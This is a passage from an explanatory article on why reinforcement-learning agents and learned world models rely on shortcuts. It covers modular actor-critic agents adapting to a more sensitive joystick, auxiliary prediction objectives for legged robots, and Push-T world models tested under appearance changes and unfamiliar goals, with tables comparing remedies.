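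Each agent had two networks, an actor that steered and a critic that estimated future reward and was used only to train the actor. A "holistic" actor or critic was a single recurrent network. A "modular" one had a recurrent part that tracked the situation and passed its output to a second part with no memory. Only the second part of the modular critic received the action being evaluated, so the recurrent part could not estimate that action's value and had to specialize in tracking the situation.

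After training, Zhang and colleagues froze the networks' weights and made the joystick 1.5 or 2 times as sensitive. An agent that repeated its old movements would overshoot the target. The modular agents made the smallest errors, about the same size as the monkeys', and linear decoders could recover position more accurately from their activations than from the other agents'. Agents with modular critics also coped better when pushed off course.

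A simplified calculation with the Kalman filter shows why. In training, the agent's prediction of its speed from the joystick had a typical error of 40 cm/s, and its observation of its speed had a typical error of 20 cm/s. The best weight to give the observation is therefore:

K = 40² / (40² + 20²) = 0.8

When the joystick is twice as sensitive and pushed fully forward, the agent predicts a speed of 200 cm/s but moves at 400 cm/s. If it observes its true speed and gives that observation a weight of 0.8, it estimates 200 + 0.8 × 200 = 360 cm/s, so its estimated position is off by 40 cm after one second. With a weight of only 0.2, it estimates 240 cm/s and is off by 160 cm, far more than the 65 cm that the task allows.

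The modular agents learned roughly the right weighting, while agents with holistic critics relied too much on the less accurate predictions. Training the holistic agents ten times as long corrected much of this, but they still did worse than the modular agents. A critic with two parts did no better than the holistic one when both parts received the action.

The modular agents therefore coped with the new joystick by relying less on their predictions. When Zhang and colleagues varied the noise in training, modular agents generalized best if their observations had been more reliable than their predictions. When observations were much noisier in testing than in training, the holistic agent did better than the modular one. The modular design helped agents learn how much to rely on prediction, but the training conditions determined whether that amount was right for the test.

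### Better inputs and extra objectives

Developers can remove a shortcut by hiding the information it depends on, such as the opponent in *Pong*. This works only if they know which information is misleading and the task doesn't require that information. Giving the agent a list of objects makes the misleading one easier to find and remove.

An explicit model of the game can depend on misleading information too. COMET, the program that Dillies and colleagues also tried on *Pong*, included a value from the game's memory in its equation for the speed of the cars in *Freeway*. That value is always −1 during play, so the equation gave correct results, and only changing the value could reveal the error. Changing it had no effect on the cars, so it was not the cause of their speed.

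Another approach is to train a network both to collect reward and to predict something. In ForageWorld, for example, researchers could no longer decode an agent's future positions once they removed the objective of reporting its current position.

*Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) measures how much information about dynamics helps legged robots cross narrow beams with a load. With 8 kg on an 8 cm beam, the basic policy succeeded 41.7% of the time. Adding a load estimate from a network trained on the true values raised this to 62.0%, and supplying the true values themselves raised it to 78.6%. With a learned feature that summarized the dynamics without stating the load, the success rate was 91.7%, or 95.3% when the feature was combined with the estimate. The load estimate describes the robot's present condition, so these results don't show that the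 policy predicts the effects of its next step.

### Explicit world models

If shortcuts come from learning to react, one remedy would be to train a network to predict what each action will do and plan with those predictions. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, tested such models on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The models learned from recordings of an expert. Each model converts images into activations and predicts how an action will change them. A planning program then uses these predictions to search for actions that lead to the goal.

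The researchers then changed the game's appearance. The table gives the percentage of successful plans. LeWM and PLDM learned their image encoders from the recordings, while DINO-WM used an image network already trained on other data.

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Colour of the agent | 12.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Colour of the background | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
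| Size of the agent | 22.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Shape of the agent | 26.0 | 52.0 | 18.0 |
| Shape of the block | 12.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

All three models did much better in a separate test on the ordinary game (78% to 94% success), so the first row is the right baseline here. LeWM and PLDM lost most of their success when the background changed colour, although this doesn't affect how anything moves. As with the red ball in *Breakout*, the models may have failed more at recognizing the objects than at predicting their movement. DINO-WM was less sensitive to colour, but its baseline was low, so it had less room to fall.

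Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, found that prediction can itself rely on a shortcut. An expert playing Push-T nearly always moves toward the block when it is far away, so a model trained on the expert's games can predict the next position accurately while ignoring the action it receives. That model is useless when a planner uses it to predict what would happen if the agent moved away from the block. The cause resembles policy confounding, except that here the expert's habits limit the model's training data.

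Nam and colleagues tested how sensitive the network was to the action by keeping the state the same, replacing the expert's action with others and measuring how much the network's activations changed. The activations changed less when the expert's behaviour was most predictable. Low sensitivity doesn't prove that the predictions were wrong, but the models also did badly on new goals that required different actions.

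These goals used the same physics and familiar positions and actions, but in combinations that were rare in the expert's games. In Avoid-T, the agent must reach a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T, it must place the block across the target to form a plus sign. In the "antigoal" task, it must push the block away from the target. The table again gives the percentage of successful plans. The last column is for a model that received the true positions and angles instead of images.

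| Task | LeWM | Sensorimotor model | DINO-WM | Model given true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training task) | 84.7 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 |
| Avoid-T | 27.3 | 85.3 | 11.3 | 100.0 |
| Stack-T | 46.0 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 70.7 |
| Push-T antigoal | 56.7 | 50.7 | 42.0 | 81.3 |

The model with the true state succeeded every time on Avoid-T, so the task can't be inherently hard. LeWM and DINO-WM probably failed because they badly encoded images of unfamiliar combinations of positions. But even the model with the true state did worse on the tasks that required pushing the block, so better image encoding wouldn't solve the whole problem. Nam and colleagues did not compare these models with ones trained on the new tasks, so some of that drop may only mean that those tasks are harder.

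The sensorimotor model has almost the same design as LeWM, but it also learns to infer each action from the states before and after it. This extra objective encourages the network to represent the effects of actions, which may explain why the model did so well on Avoid-T. However, the model still failed on Stack-T, where it did worse than LeWM. The two models also differ in other ways, including how much history they receive, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra objective.

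Accurate forecasts don't guarantee good plans either. In a two-room navigation task, a video-generating model called DriftWorld had about 100 times less prediction error on new routes than on the training task, yet its planning success fell from 90% to 73%. Maes and colleagues also found that prediction errors in Push-T were about as large for successful plans as for failed ones. A small error about whether the agent touches the block may harm a plan more than a large error about something irrelevant to the goal.

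Nam and colleagues prove that a world model can generalize to combinations of states and actions it wasn't trained on if each part of the next state depends on only a few variables, and if the model has correctly learned how those variables interact across the range it will need. For example, in a task where an agent pushes a block, the agent's next position when it isn't touching anything depends on its current position and action, but not on where the block is. The model can learn this with the block in one place and apply it with the block in another. Contact is harder because the block's movement depends on where and how the agent pushes it.

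Even a large set of expert recordings may not contain enough variety to learn the effects of actions. Developers can add actions that an expert wouldn't take, which also helps separate what an action causes from what usually follows it. Vafa and colleagues' taxi experiment fits this explanation, since networks trained on random routes handled detours far better than networks trained on the shortest routes.

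The table compares what the different training conditions achieve.

| Condition | What it removes | Evidence | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many levels | Memorized responses to particular levels | Cobbe and colleagues needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap | Correlations that hold in every level |
| Levels chosen by regret | Wrong goals that rarely cost reward | Agents learned the right goal from rarer examples than with random sampling | Finding revealing levels and estimating the best possible score |
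| Varied physics with memory | Fixed responses suited to one set of conditions | The robot hand adapted within seconds and slowed down after memory resets | Conditions outside the training range, and cautious rules that suit every condition |
| Separate networks for memory and choice | Poor weighting of observations and predictions | Zhang and colleagues' modular agents coped best with a more sensitive joystick | Tests that call for a different weighting |
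| Removing misleading inputs | Reliance on a known false cue | *Pong* agents played well without seeing the opponent | False cues that nobody has identified |
| Extra prediction objectives | The lack of any direct reward for accuracy | Load estimates raised robots' success on a narrow beam from 41.7% to 62.0% | Whether the policy forecasts the effects of its actions |
| Explicit world model | The need to learn a separate policy for each goal | Models planned well on the tasks they had trained on | Changes in appearance, and actions that the expert rarely took |
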